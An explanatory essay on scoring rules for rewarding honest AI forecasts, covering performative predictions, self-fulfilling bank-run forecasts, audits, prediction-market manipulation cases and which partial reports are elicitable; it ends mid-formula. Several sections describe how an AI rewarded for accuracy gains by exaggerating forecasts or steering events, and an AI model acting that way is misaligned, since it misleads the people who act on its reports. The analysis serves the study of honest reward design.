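# Rewarding AI honesty only on outcomes the AI cannot influence

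## Honest forecasts, scoring rules and influence over the outcome

An AI system that forecasts events can be rewarded for accuracy using a scoring rule, a formula that computes a score from the probability it reported and whether the event happened. Statisticians have known since the 1950s how to choose the formula so that reporting one's true belief earns the highest score on average. This result assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event. An AI system often can, either through its own actions or because people read its forecasts and change their plans. One response is to score the system only on the parts of an outcome that stay the same whatever it does or reports. Two questions for the theory of scoring rules are whether this ensures honest reports and how much useful information it gives up.

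### Belief, report and honesty

A forecaster's belief is a probability distribution, which gives each possible outcome a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. A report is what the forecaster tells the person who asked, and it is honest if it matches the belief. Accuracy depends on how well the belief matches the world. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70 per cent likely and says so is honest, even if it rains on only 40 per cent of such days. If the forecaster correctly believes the chance is 40 per cent but announces 70 per cent to sell umbrellas, the report is dishonest even though the belief is accurate.

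Many tests of language models conflate honesty with accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures them separately, using propositions with known answers, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4). Neutral questions, asked three times, establish what the model believes, and for yes/no propositions two indirect questions check that the belief is consistent. A separate prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose. The benchmark counts a lie if the model's statement under this pressure contradicts its belief, and an inaccuracy if the belief contradicts the facts. Among 27 models, all from early 2025 or before and since superseded, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). Current models may well score differently,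 but a gain in accuracy is not evidence of a gain in honesty.

All this assumes that an AI system has beliefs. Ren and colleagues define a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie, and they record no belief where its answers are inconsistent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, assumes that one can ascribe explicit beliefs to the model. This assumption is weaker than it might seem, because nobody has to read the belief to reward an honest report of it. It is enough that the system chooses its reports as if it were maximising its expected score under some probability distribution, which can then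 stand in for its belief.

### The Brier score

A scoring rule is a formula that pays a reporter according to its report and the outcome that then occurs, with higher scores better. The best-known example comes from meteorology. When Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up the grading of weather forecasts at the US Weather Bureau, the subject had been controversial for more than half a century, partly because meteorologists could not agree on a scale of goodness. For an event that either happens or does not, his score in its simplest form is

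score = −(r − y)²

where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The highest possible score is 0, for a forecaster who was certain and right. The lowest is −1, for one who was certain and wrong.

Take a forecaster who believes that the probability of rain is 0.7 and is deciding what to report. With probability 0.7 it rains and the score is −(1 − r)². With probability 0.3 it stays dry and the score is −r². The expected score is therefore

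−0.7(1 − r)² − 0.3r² = −0.21 − (r − 0.7)²

The squared term on the right is zero at r = 0.7 and lowers the score at every other value of r. Reporting 0.7 scores −0.21 on average, reporting 0.5 or 0.9 scores −0.25, and reporting 1 scores −0.30.

Some sensible-looking scoring formulas reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose the score were minus the distance between report and outcome, −|r − y|. A forecaster who thought rain 70 per cent likely would have an expected score of −0.7 + 0.4r, which is highest at r = 1, so they would do best to report that rain is certain.

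A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief maximises the expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Border, in *Convexity and incentive design*, points out that a constant payment is proper too, but it isn't strictly proper because it gives the forecaster no reason to either lie or tell the truth. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the negative of this score is the loss that developers minimise when they train large language models. Frongillo and Waggoner, in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, treat scoring rules and machine learning loss functions as the same object in general, so the theory applies to ordinary training as much as to payments to human experts.

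Properness also assumes that the forecaster cares only about its average score. Under the Brier score, a forecaster that especially wanted to avoid very low scores would report probabilities closer to 0.5 than it believed, because that makes its worst possible score less bad.

### The best expected score and why it is convex

How much an honest forecaster can expect to earn depends on the belief itself. Write S(Q, P) for the expected score of someone who reports Q when the outcome follows the distribution P. The best expected score for a forecaster who believes P is

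G(P) = max over all reports Q of S(Q, P)

and under a proper scoring rule this equals S(P, P), the expected score of the honest report. For the Brier score, with p the believed probability of a yes/no event, G(p) = −p(1 − p). That gives −0.25 at p = 0.5, −0.21 at p = 0.7, and 0 at either end, where the forecaster is certain. (Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, count the squared error on "yes" and on "no" separately, so their G for the Brier score is −2p(1 − p).)

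The curve sags between its two ends when plotted against p. A function with this shape is convex, meaning that a straight line drawn between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. G is convex for every scoring rule. For a fixed report of 0.9, for example, the expected Brier score is −0.81 + 0.80p, a straight line in the belief p. Every other report also gives a straight line. The forecaster knows its own belief and picks the report whose line is highest there, so G is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, which can bend upwards but never downwards. This argument does not require the scoring rule to be proper or the reports to be full probability distributions.

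Because G is convex, free information never lowers a forecaster's best expected score. Suppose the chance of rain is either 0.2 or 0.8, depending on which way a weather front has moved, and the two cases are equally likely. A forecaster who does not know which way the front has moved reports 0.5 and expects a score of −0.25. One who checks first reports 0.2 or 0.8 and expects −0.16 in both cases.

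Conversely, a proper scoring rule can be built from a convex function, as the statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery later made the construction rigorous. For a yes/no event, take a straight line that touches the curve G at the reported probability and otherwise lies on or below it. The forecaster's score is the line's height at p = 1 if the event happens and its height at p = 0 if it does not. For G(p) = −p(1 − p) and a report of 0.7, these heights are −0.09 and −0.49, which are the Brier scores −(0.7 − 1)² and −0.7². A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects a score equal to the line's height at p, which is G(p) after an honest report and lower after any other if G is strictly convex (its graph contains no straight stretch). Any bounded, strictly convex function yields a strictly proper scoring rule in this way, so the designer of the reward has many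 to choose from.

### The assumption that the forecaster cannot influence the event

An earlier version of this theorem appeared in a short 1956 paper by John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence. According to Border, McCarthy stated it without proof. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalised it using convex analysis. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that he had wanted to find a way to pay a weatherman so that he would reveal "his actual subjective probabilities".

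The fourth assumption in McCarthy's theory is that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever asks for the forecast and pays for it. A weatherman, for example, cannot make it rain. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes this assumption and finds that most work on scoring rules also assumes that the forecast itself cannot influence the event.

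The forecaster must not be able to influence the outcome because properness compares different reports against one fixed belief. In the calculation with the Brier score, the report r varied while the belief stayed at 0.7. If the probability of rain changed with the report, or with something the forecaster did before or after reporting, we would have to judge each report against a different belief, and properness would no longer tell us which report was best. A forecaster could also gain by pushing the probability towards a value at which G is higher.

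McCarthy did consider the opposite extreme. His letter to Shubik mentions a conjecture, which grew out of the 1956 paper, that when the outcome of a business depends entirely on one contractor, the only way to motivate that contractor fully is to sell them the business. This would help with a contractor who works too little, but it does little for someone who wants a truthful forecast from a party that can make the forecast come true.

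### Steering by action and steering through the report

Steering an outcome means changing its probability. An outcome is unsteerable for a given AI system if its probability distribution is the same whatever the system does or reports. The definition must include both actions and reports because the system can influence an outcome through either.

The first way a forecaster can influence an outcome is by acting on it directly. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) give the example of a company that runs an internal prediction market, in which employees trade contracts that pay out depending on whether a new product is successfully released. An employee who has bet on failure has a reason to sabotage the product, even if the forecast persuades nobody or stays secret until after the release date.

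A forecaster can also influence the outcome through the report itself. Boeken and colleagues observe that a forecast of heavy traffic may lead drivers to choose other roads, so the predicted jam fails to form. Researchers call a forecast performative if it changes the probability of what it forecasts. A forecast can do this by influencing a single reader. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) describes a hiring committee whose decision on whether and when to make a candidate an offer depends partly on the estimated chance that the candidate would accept. An expert who favours one candidate could shade the estimate accordingly. That expert's motive for influencing the outcome comes from outside the scoring rule, whereas the employee with a bet on failure is motivated by the payment for the forecast.

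Taking away an AI system's tools and network access limits its actions but may do little to limit the influence of its reports. Some AI safety researchers have proposed going further and building "oracle" systems, which make predictions but do not autonomously pursue goals. Yet an oracle still influences events as long as anyone reads its reports and acts on them. For example, Oesterheld and colleagues describe an AI whose stock price predictions might influence whether people buy or sell.

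### Coarsened outcomes and coarsened reports

Whoever designs the reward can throw away detail in two places, and the word "coarse" fits both.

A coarsened outcome has had some of its detail removed before scoring. For example, if a scorer records rain gauge readings of 3.2 and 14 millimetres both as "rain", the two count as one outcome and the score cannot depend on the difference. The forecaster can still report a full probability distribution over the remaining outcomes.

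A coarsened report limits what the forecaster may say. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, suggest that someone deciding whether to take an umbrella doesn't need the entire probability distribution of tomorrow's rainfall. The expected amount is enough, or just advice on whether to take one. The score can still depend on the exact amount of rain that falls. People have long wanted simple reports. When a forecaster in Western Australia began attaching rough probabilities to his forecasts in 1905, E. B. Garriott objected, in a note that Border cites, that the American public wanted forecasts "expressed concisely and in unequivocal terms". Only some summaries of a belief, including the mean, are elicitable, meaning that some scoring rule makes the true value the unique best report.

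Coarsening the outcome and coarsening the report affect steering differently. Suppose two bridges cross a river, and a published traffic forecast changes how drivers split between them but not the total number of crossings. Scoring the forecaster only on the total coarsens the outcome, so the reward no longer depends on the split. Asking only which bridge will be busier coarsens the report, but the reward still depends on the split, and naming one bridge is enough to send drivers to the other.

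## Why a reward for accuracy also pays for steering

A forecaster that can influence an event can improve its score by making the event more predictable, even if every report is honest. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5 and the forecaster can raise it to 0.9 before reporting. Under the Brier score, the best expected score for an event with probability p is −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 at 0.5 and −0.09 at 0.9. Raising the probability and then truthfully reporting 0.9 therefore gains 0.16 on average. Lowering it to 0.1 would gain just as much. Under the logarithmic score, the gain in either direction is larger, about 0.37.

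Choosing another scoring rule does not remove this incentive. A forecaster would be indifferent to steering only if G, the best expected score, were flat, but G is strictly convex under a strictly proper rule. So from any probability between 0 and 1, pushing the probability in at least one direction raises G.

The designer can influence which direction of steering the reward favors. Suppose the forecaster receives the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 whenever the event happens. The bonus does not depend on the report, so honest reporting is still optimal, but G becomes −p(1 − p) + p = p². This increases as p goes from 0 to 1, so the forecaster now gains by making the event more likely, whatever its initial probability. No such bonus can make G flat, because it only adds a straight line to G, which leaves the curvature unchanged.

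The incentive to steer the outcome also continues after the forecaster reports. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reported 0.7 scores 0.40 better if the event happens than if it does not, so they are in effect betting on it. Only a report of exactly 0.5 leaves the forecaster with no stake in the outcome.

### Forecasts that are true once announced

Announcing a forecast can also change the event's probability. If the forecaster announces a probability r, the event then has probability f(r). Oesterheld and colleagues call r a fixed point if f(r) = r, meaning that the forecast is true once announced, and they use this as their standard of honesty.

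Their example is a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these three forecasts are fixed points. None of them earns the best Brier score.

| Announced probability of a run | True probability once announced | Expected Brier score |
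|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

An AI that maximised its Brier score would announce that a bank run was certain, which would make a run 94.6 per cent likely. If it had announced 10 per cent instead, that forecast would also have made itself accurate. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises false certainty more severely, the best report is about 97 per cent, and the true probability is then about 94 per cent. Even an AI limited to fixed points, meaning forecasts that are still accurate once announced, would have to choose between one that keeps the bank safe and one that makes a run probable, and the Brier score gives it no reason to prefer the safe bank.

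### Why exaggeration pays

The best report can be false even when there is only one fixed point. Suppose investors read a forecast of whether a start-up will raise the money it needs. A forecast of 0.7 would be true once announced, and every percentage point added to the forecast raises the true probability by a quarter of a point. If the forecaster announces 0.7 + d, its expected Brier score works out as

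−0.21 + 0.1d − 0.5d²

The middle term is the gain from steering. A forecaster that reports about 0.7 scores about 0.4 higher if the start-up succeeds than if it fails, and exaggerating by d makes success 0.25d more likely. The last term is mostly the penalty for inaccuracy. It grows with the square of d, so for small exaggerations the gain is larger than the penalty. The expected score is highest at d = 0.1, where the forecaster announces 0.8, the true probability is 0.725, and the expected score is −0.205 instead of −0.21. This gain is so small that a system that optimised its score only roughly might never find it, but the forecast investors receive is 7.5 percentage points too high.

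A fixed point short of certainty can be the best report only if small changes in the report have no effect on the event, or if the forecaster would get the same score there whether or not the event happens. Either condition would hold only by coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the chance that the best report is such a fixed point is zero. They also prove that no strictly proper scoring rule is safe in every environment. For any such rule and any fixed point short of certainty, they construct an environment where that is the only fixed point and some other report scores higher.

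### How wrong the best report can be

The size of the error depends on the strength of the influence and the shape of the scoring rule. For two outcomes, the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues derive is

|r − f(r)| ≤ influence × |G′(r)| / G″(r)

Here r is the best report, influence is the change in the true probability per unit change in the report, G′ is the slope of G, and G″ is its curvature. For the Brier score, the right-hand side is influence × |r − 0.5|. In the start-up example this gives 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, the error found above. If the influence is always below some limit L < 1, there is only one fixed point, and its distance from the best report is at most the right-hand side divided by 1 − L.

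By the formula, the error is small if G's slope is small compared with its curvature everywhere. For the exponential curve G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/K at every point. For yes/no events, a designer who knows an upper limit on the influence can therefore make the error as small as desired by choosing a large enough K.

In practice, such a rule would be hard to use. To keep the error below one percentage point when the influence may be as high as 0.5, K must be 50. A small misreport then lowers the forecaster's expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. An AI trained on this score might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule offering this kind of guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.

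The exponential rule also leaves the forecaster with an incentive to steer. Its G rises from 0 to 1, so the forecaster gains by making the event more likely. With a large K, the newspaper's AI would announce a probability of about 0.9 and be right, having helped cause the run.

With three or more outcomes, even accuracy is no longer guaranteed. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any given strength of influence, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the best report's error stays below a certain level. When the influence is weak, that level is at least proportional to the influence's strength.

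A rough geometric argument shows why. With three outcomes, a belief is a point in a triangle, and G is a surface above the triangle. In a three-way election, overstating candidate B's chances at C's expense might lead voters to unite behind A, so the forecaster would be misreporting in one direction to steer in another. If it misreports along a contour line of G and this pushes the true distribution toward higher values of G, the error it chooses is roughly the strength of its influence times the contour's radius of curvature. Keeping the error small everywhere would require every contour to bend tightly, but the contours of a convex function lie inside one another, so some must be wide.

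### The simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues also computed best reports under the Brier score in simple simulated worlds. With two outcomes, they varied the influence from 0 to 1 and tried every position of the fixed point. The largest errors matched the theoretical bound up to an influence of 0.5, where a report could be wrong by as much as 25 percentage points. Above 0.5, the largest error shrank because the true probability followed the report more closely and reports cannot go below 0 or above 1.

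One simulation generated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes. Each world had five randomly drawn probability distributions, one for what would happen if a report declared each outcome certain. A less confident report produced the corresponding mixture of these distributions. The simulation excluded 52 worlds in which the computation took more than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the distance between the best report and the true distribution averaged 0.100, with a median of 0.076. A report that overstates one outcome by seven percentage points and understates another by seven has a distance of about 0.1. The best reports were on average 0.152 away from the fixed point. The bound based on influence alone was far too pessimistic here, exceeding the actual error by 0.40 on average.

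These worlds respond unusually strongly to forecasts. The regression line fitted to the results implies an average influence of about 0.56, so a change in the forecast could move the true distribution by more than half as much. A harvest forecast is unlikely to affect the harvest that much, but a forecast that a bank will fail could have an effect that large if depositors act on it.

### Paying a flat fee and auditing the forecaster

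Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers whether the threat of an audit could restore honesty. In Chan's model, an event has some probability p before anyone forecasts it, and the forecast then changes that probability in one of two ways. Under "drift", the probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, as when a forecast of inflation leads people to buy early, which pushes up prices. Under "reversion", a confident forecast moves the probability towards 0.5, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay at home. The forecaster also expects an audit penalty that grows with the distance between its forecast and p.

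Chan proves that adding this penalty to a strictly proper score does not make p the best report in either model, however large the penalty, unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1. Near p, the gain from steering is proportional to the exaggeration but the penalty is proportional to its square, so a small enough exaggeration is still worthwhile. A harsher audit does reduce the exaggeration. In the start-up example, which follows the drift model, Chan's formula for the Brier score gives an exaggeration of 0.1/(1 + m) if the expected penalty is m/2 times the squared exaggeration. The forecaster overstates the probability by 10 percentage points without audits and by one point with m = 9. Under reversion the bias has the opposite sign, so someone who does not know how the audience will react cannot tell which way to correct a forecast.

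Chan proposes to stop rewarding accuracy and give the forecaster a fixed fee. Only the audit penalty then depends on the report, so the forecaster's best policy is to report p. This works only if the auditor can detect departures from p, which is the number the user wanted in the first place. Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one, and that it is unclear how anyone would impose an audit penalty on an algorithmic system. Scoring rules were appealing partly because nobody needed to know the forecaster's belief, and an audit loses this advantage.

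Chan also measures honesty against the probability before the announcement. Under reversion, this can reward a forecast that the announcement makes false. If p is 0.9 and the forecaster announces 0.9, the true probability falls to 0.64. The forecast that would be true once announced is about 0.78.

### Bets on outcomes that the bettor can influence

People have steered outcomes that others were betting on in prediction markets. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, took a few seconds at the end of an earnings call to read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Users of Kalshi and Polymarket had bet $84,000 on which words would come up in the call, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025).

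A 2026 case against George Santos, a former US congressman, documents both the bets and the influence. Santos traded contracts on whether he would attend the State of the Union address on February 24. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) describes what the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), found. Santos began buying "yes" contracts on February 12. On February 22 he asked his followers on X what suit he should wear, the price rose, and he sold at a profit. The next day he posted a video insisting that he would attend, and about 40 minutes later he began buying "no" contracts. On the day of the address he posted that he was watching from an airport, and he again sold at a profit. He agreed to give up about $17,500 in profits, pay a penalty of the same size and stop trading for three years. The case was the CFTC's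 first enforcement action alleging market manipulation in a prediction market.

Santos made money by moving the price. A scoring rule that pays only on the final outcome would have prevented this, but it would still have paid him for predicting with certainty that he would be absent and then staying away.

Kalshi bars anyone with influence over an outcome from trading on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". According to NPR's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life* (2026), the exchange banned Santos in August 2026 and fined him $71,356, and it suspended several political candidates who had bet on their own races. An exchange can exclude such forecasters because it has plenty of others. Someone who wants forecasts from one widely read AI system cannot exclude it from every question it might influence, but could choose not to reward it on some outcomes.

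Even weather forecasts may be less safe to reward than McCarthy's example of the weatherman suggests, because they are scored against measurements that someone could tamper with. In April 2026 French police were investigating possible tampering with a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris. According to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), a trader had made thousands of dollars on Polymarket from an unusual spike in temperature. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the French weather service had inspected the station and filed a complaint.

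### The objection that a pure predictor has no goals

One might object that Santos wanted money, whereas a system trained only to predict wants nothing and so has no reason to steer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a careful version of this view. It argues that a model can predict what agents will do, and what will follow, without becoming an agent that chooses its predictions to influence events. The argument requires the model's training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that the effects of a deployed prediction never feed back into the model's objective or selection.

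The mathematical results above assume only that the AI gives the report with the highest expected score, counting the report's own effect on the outcome. The newspaper's AI need not have goals in the everyday sense, care about banks, or plan beyond its next report. Whether a particular system meets this assumption depends on how training selects its reports.

This is not true of some procedures. Suppose a forecaster in the start-up example first announces 0.5, which makes the true probability 0.65. It then announces 0.65, which raises the probability to 0.6875, and it keeps reporting the probability that its last report produced. The reports approach 0.7 and never go beyond it, because the forecaster treats the probability as given at each step. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning methods of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. If there are several fixed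 points, which one the system reaches depends on the starting point and other accidents of training, not on the score.

A model trained only on records of events from before its first forecast cannot improve its score by influencing those events. This becomes possible if training uses outcomes that the model's own forecasts have affected. *Predictors as Agents* describes a system that learns to predict what a video camera in an AI laboratory will record. If researchers consult its predictions when they choose research directions or hire staff, the predictions change what the camera later records.

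Selection between models can have the same effect. Suppose a developer tests two versions of the newspaper's AI on many banks like the one above and keeps the one with the better Brier score. A version that always announces that a run is certain averages −0.054, while one that truthfully announces a 10 per cent chance averages −0.09. The developer keeps the first, whether or not either version has a goal.

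## Which partial reports can be elicited honestly

A forecaster scored on only part of an outcome has to report less than a full probability distribution. For some partial reports, no scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy, and some natural ways of ignoring outcomes reward exaggeration. These problems arise even if the forecaster cannot influence events, which is the case in all the results below.

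### A test for summaries of a belief

A property, meaning a summary of a probability distribution such as its mean or median, is elicitable if some scoring rule makes its true value the unique best report. For the mean, squared error works. Suppose the forecaster reports a number r, the outcome is a number y, such as millimetres of rain, and the score is −(r − y)². The expected score is then

−(variance of the belief) − (r − mean of the belief)²

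The report affects only the last term, which is highest when r equals the mean.

The formula −|r − y| elicits the median instead, which is why it fails for probabilities. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, the median is 1 whenever rain is more likely than not. Frongillo and Waggoner note that in machine learning, training a model on squared error teaches it to predict means, while training on absolute error teaches it to predict medians.

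In *Eliciting Private Information from Selfish Agents*, Frongillo (2013) tells a parable about a manager who chooses such formulas carelessly. She pays weather forecasters $50 times the probability they gave to what happened, plus $30 if their rainfall figure is within 0.1 inches of the true amount. Soon nearly all the reported probabilities of rain are 0 or 1, and almost a third of the forecasts of certain rain are paired with a rainfall figure of zero inches. Both patterns maximise the forecasters' pay. The first payment is equivalent to −|r − y|, so claiming certainty pays best. The bonus favours naming the most likely amount, which can be zero even when rain is more likely than not, because the probability of rain is spread over many possible amounts.

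The manager could fix her formulas, but for some properties no formula works. *Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013) gives a short test, credited to Kent Osband's 1985 work, that rules out many of them. If two beliefs have the same value of an elicitable property, every mixture of them must also have that value.

To see why, suppose that the report r is best under the belief P and also under the belief Q. Let M be a mixture that gives P the weight λ and Q the weight 1 − λ. For any other report x,

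S(r, M) = λS(r, P) + (1 − λ)S(r, Q)

≥ λS(x, P) + (1 − λ)S(x, Q)

= S(x, M)

The equalities hold because an expected score is an average over outcomes, and the inequality holds because r is best under both P and Q. So r is also best under M. If the scoring rule elicits the property, only the property's true value is best under M, so r must be that value.

The beliefs that give a property the same value form a level set. The test requires every level set to be convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members. Likewise, the best expected score, G, must be flat across all beliefs that share a best report, because each report corresponds to a straight line or flat surface that touches the graph of G from below. Frongillo and Kash use this to prove that some properties are not elicitable, by showing that no convex function is flat in the required places. One example is the shortest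 interval that contains the outcome with a given probability.

The mean passes the test, since mixing two beliefs with a mean of 10 gives another belief with a mean of 10. The median and the most likely value also pass. The variance fails because being certain that the outcome will be 0 and being certain that it will be 1 are both beliefs with variance 0, but an even mixture of them has variance 0.25. Any scoring rule that made people with either certainty report 0 would also make 0 a best report for someone who thought the two outcomes equally likely.

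Some properties pass the test and still cannot be elicited. One is the worst outcome that a forecaster considers possible. Its level sets are convex, because mixing two beliefs with the same worst outcome does not change it, but Ziegel proves that no scoring rule elicits it. Under such a rule, a forecaster who gave disaster even a one-in-a-trillion chance would have to get their best expected score by reporting "disaster". As that chance shrinks to zero, their expected score for each report approaches that of a forecaster who is certain that there will be no disaster. The second forecaster would therefore do at least as well by reporting "disaster" as by telling the truth, so the rule would fail for them.

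The most likely value is elicitable if there is a finite list of outcomes. The scorer can give a score of 1 for naming the outcome that occurs and 0 otherwise. Frongillo and Waggoner report, citing a 2014 proof by Heinrich, that the peak of a probability density on a continuous scale is not elicitable. The bonus in the parable instead elicits the midpoint of the 0.2-inch interval with the highest probability, which approaches the peak as the interval narrows.

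The peak and the worst case can both jump when a belief changes only slightly. If a property instead varies continuously with the belief and takes a continuous range of values, it is elicitable exactly when its level sets are convex, as a paper presented at Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop* proves.

### Building a score from small bets

Frongillo says that Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008) were perhaps the first to ask in general which properties are elicitable and which scoring rules elicit them. For single-number properties, they showed that a scoring rule works if and only if it amounts to a series of small bets, one for each threshold up to the report.

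The idea goes back to Savage, who described a way to learn how much someone values a commodity. The person names a price, then buys one unit at each of a series of evenly spaced prices from zero up to the price they named. If they name too high a price, they have to buy some units for more than they think a unit is worth, and if they name too low a price, they miss some bargains.

To elicit a forecaster's mean rainfall, replace the units with bets. For each threshold t, the bet pays in proportion to y − t, so it is worth taking exactly when the forecaster's mean is above t. Reporting r means accepting the bets for all thresholds from 0 to r. If each bet pays 2(y − t) per unit of threshold, the total is

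2ry − r² = y² − (r − y)²

This is the squared-error score plus y², a term the report cannot affect. The designer may set different stakes at different thresholds, such as higher stakes near the height of a flood barrier, and the mean remains the best report as long as the stakes are positive.

The variance of a belief cannot be elicited honestly because no suitable bets exist for it. A bet on whether the variance exceeds 0.1 would have to be unattractive to someone certain of 0 and to someone certain of 1, so it could not make money on either outcome. Someone who thought the two outcomes equally likely would then have no reason to take it either, even though their belief has a variance of 0.25.

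### Asking for two summaries at once

The variance becomes elicitable if the forecaster also has to report the mean. The variance equals the mean of y² minus the square of the mean of y, and means are elicitable. If m is the reported mean and v the reported variance, one score that works is

−(m − y)² − (v + m² − y²)²

The score is best when m is the mean of y and v + m² is the mean of y², so the best v is the variance of y. Convexity is no longer an obstacle, because a forecaster certain of 0 and a forecaster certain of 1 now give different reports, (0, 0) and (1, 0), and a mixture of their beliefs doesn't have to give either one.

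Frongillo and Waggoner call the quantity of information needed to recover a property in this way its elicitation complexity. The variance has complexity 2, and the peak of a density has infinite complexity. Another solution is to observe the outcome more than once. If y₁ and y₂ are independent draws from the same distribution, the expected value of half their squared difference equals the variance, so the forecaster can report that expected value. This could work for repeated measurements, but not for the result of one election.

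Bank regulation is a harder case. Value at Risk at the 5 per cent level is the loss that a bank has only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. Expected Shortfall is its average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Value at Risk is elicitable, but it does not reflect how large the losses beyond the threshold might be, and in 2012 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision was considering a switch to Expected Shortfall. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting had proved in 2011 that Expected Shortfall is not elicitable.

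A small example shows the failure. A certain loss of $10 million has an Expected Shortfall of $10 million. A 2.5 per cent chance of losing $20 million, with no loss otherwise, has the same Expected Shortfall, because half of the worst 5 per cent of cases are losses of $20 million and the other half are no loss. An even mixture of these two beliefs has an Expected Shortfall of $12.5 million, because a quarter of the worst 5 per cent of cases are losses of $20 million and the rest are losses of $10 million.

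Fissler and Ziegel (2015) proved in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that, under mild conditions, Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall are elicitable as a pair. This refuted Frongillo and Kash's conjecture that a non-elicitable property can be elicited as part of a group only if the group can be rewritten as a list of elicitable properties, as the mean and variance can.

A score for the pair can work as follows. The bank reports a Value at Risk q, and the actual loss is L. The scorer computes

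X = q + max(L − q, 0)/0.05

The mean of X equals the Expected Shortfall if q is the true Value at Risk, and is larger otherwise. The bank also forecasts this mean, and the scorer grades the forecast with a strictly proper rule for means, chosen so that the best possible expected score falls as the mean rises. The bank therefore gains by making the mean of X as low as possible, which requires reporting the true Value at Risk as q. Its best forecast of the mean is then the true Expected Shortfall.

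### Multiple-choice questions

A forecast can also be a choice from a short list of answers. Lambert and Shoham (2009) asked when payments can make the truthful answer to a multiple-choice question the best one to give.

For a yes/no event, each answer must cover a single interval of probabilities. Suppose the answers are "unlikely" for probabilities below 0.2, "possible" from 0.2 to 0.6, and "likely" above 0.6. These payments work:

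| Answer | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0 | 0 |
| Possible | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Likely | 1.2 | −0.8 |

Reporting "possible" instead of "unlikely" adds a bet that is favourable when the probability is above 0.2, and reporting "likely" adds a second bet that is favourable when it is above 0.6.

By contrast, no payments can elicit honest answers to "Are you at least 80 per cent sure either way?" if the only answers are "sure" and "not sure". If the payments make "sure" the better answer for someone who gives the event a probability of 0.1 and for someone who gives it 0.9, they also make it the better answer for someone at 0.5, who should say "not sure". Splitting "sure" into "yes" and "no" solves the problem. The scorer can then pay 0.2 for a right answer, charge 0.8 for a wrong one and pay nothing for "not sure".

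With three or more outcomes, convex answer regions do not guarantee that a report can be elicited honestly. Suppose candidates A, B and C are standing for election, and a forecaster is told to say "A" if A has at least an even chance of winning, and otherwise to name whichever of B and C is more likely to win. Each answer covers a convex set of beliefs, but no payment rule would always give the forecaster an incentive to follow these instructions.

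The reason is that the expected payment for each answer is a linear function of the belief. Along the line of beliefs where A's chance is exactly 0.5, "A" must tie in expected payment with "B" wherever B is likelier than C, and with "C" wherever C is likelier than B. If two linear functions are equal on part of a line, they are equal along all of it. So all three answers tie along the whole line, and the difference between the expected payments for "B" and "C" can depend only on A's chance. The forecaster would then have no reason to name the likelier of the two.

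Asking for more information helps here too. The scorer can ask whether A has at least an even chance of winning and, separately, whether B or C is more likely to win, and reward each answer. More simply, the scorer can ask who is most likely to win and give a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

Lambert and Shoham found that suitable payments exist exactly when the answer regions form a power diagram. To draw one, give each answer i a point sᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and assign each belief p to the answer for which

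|p − sᵢ|² − wᵢ

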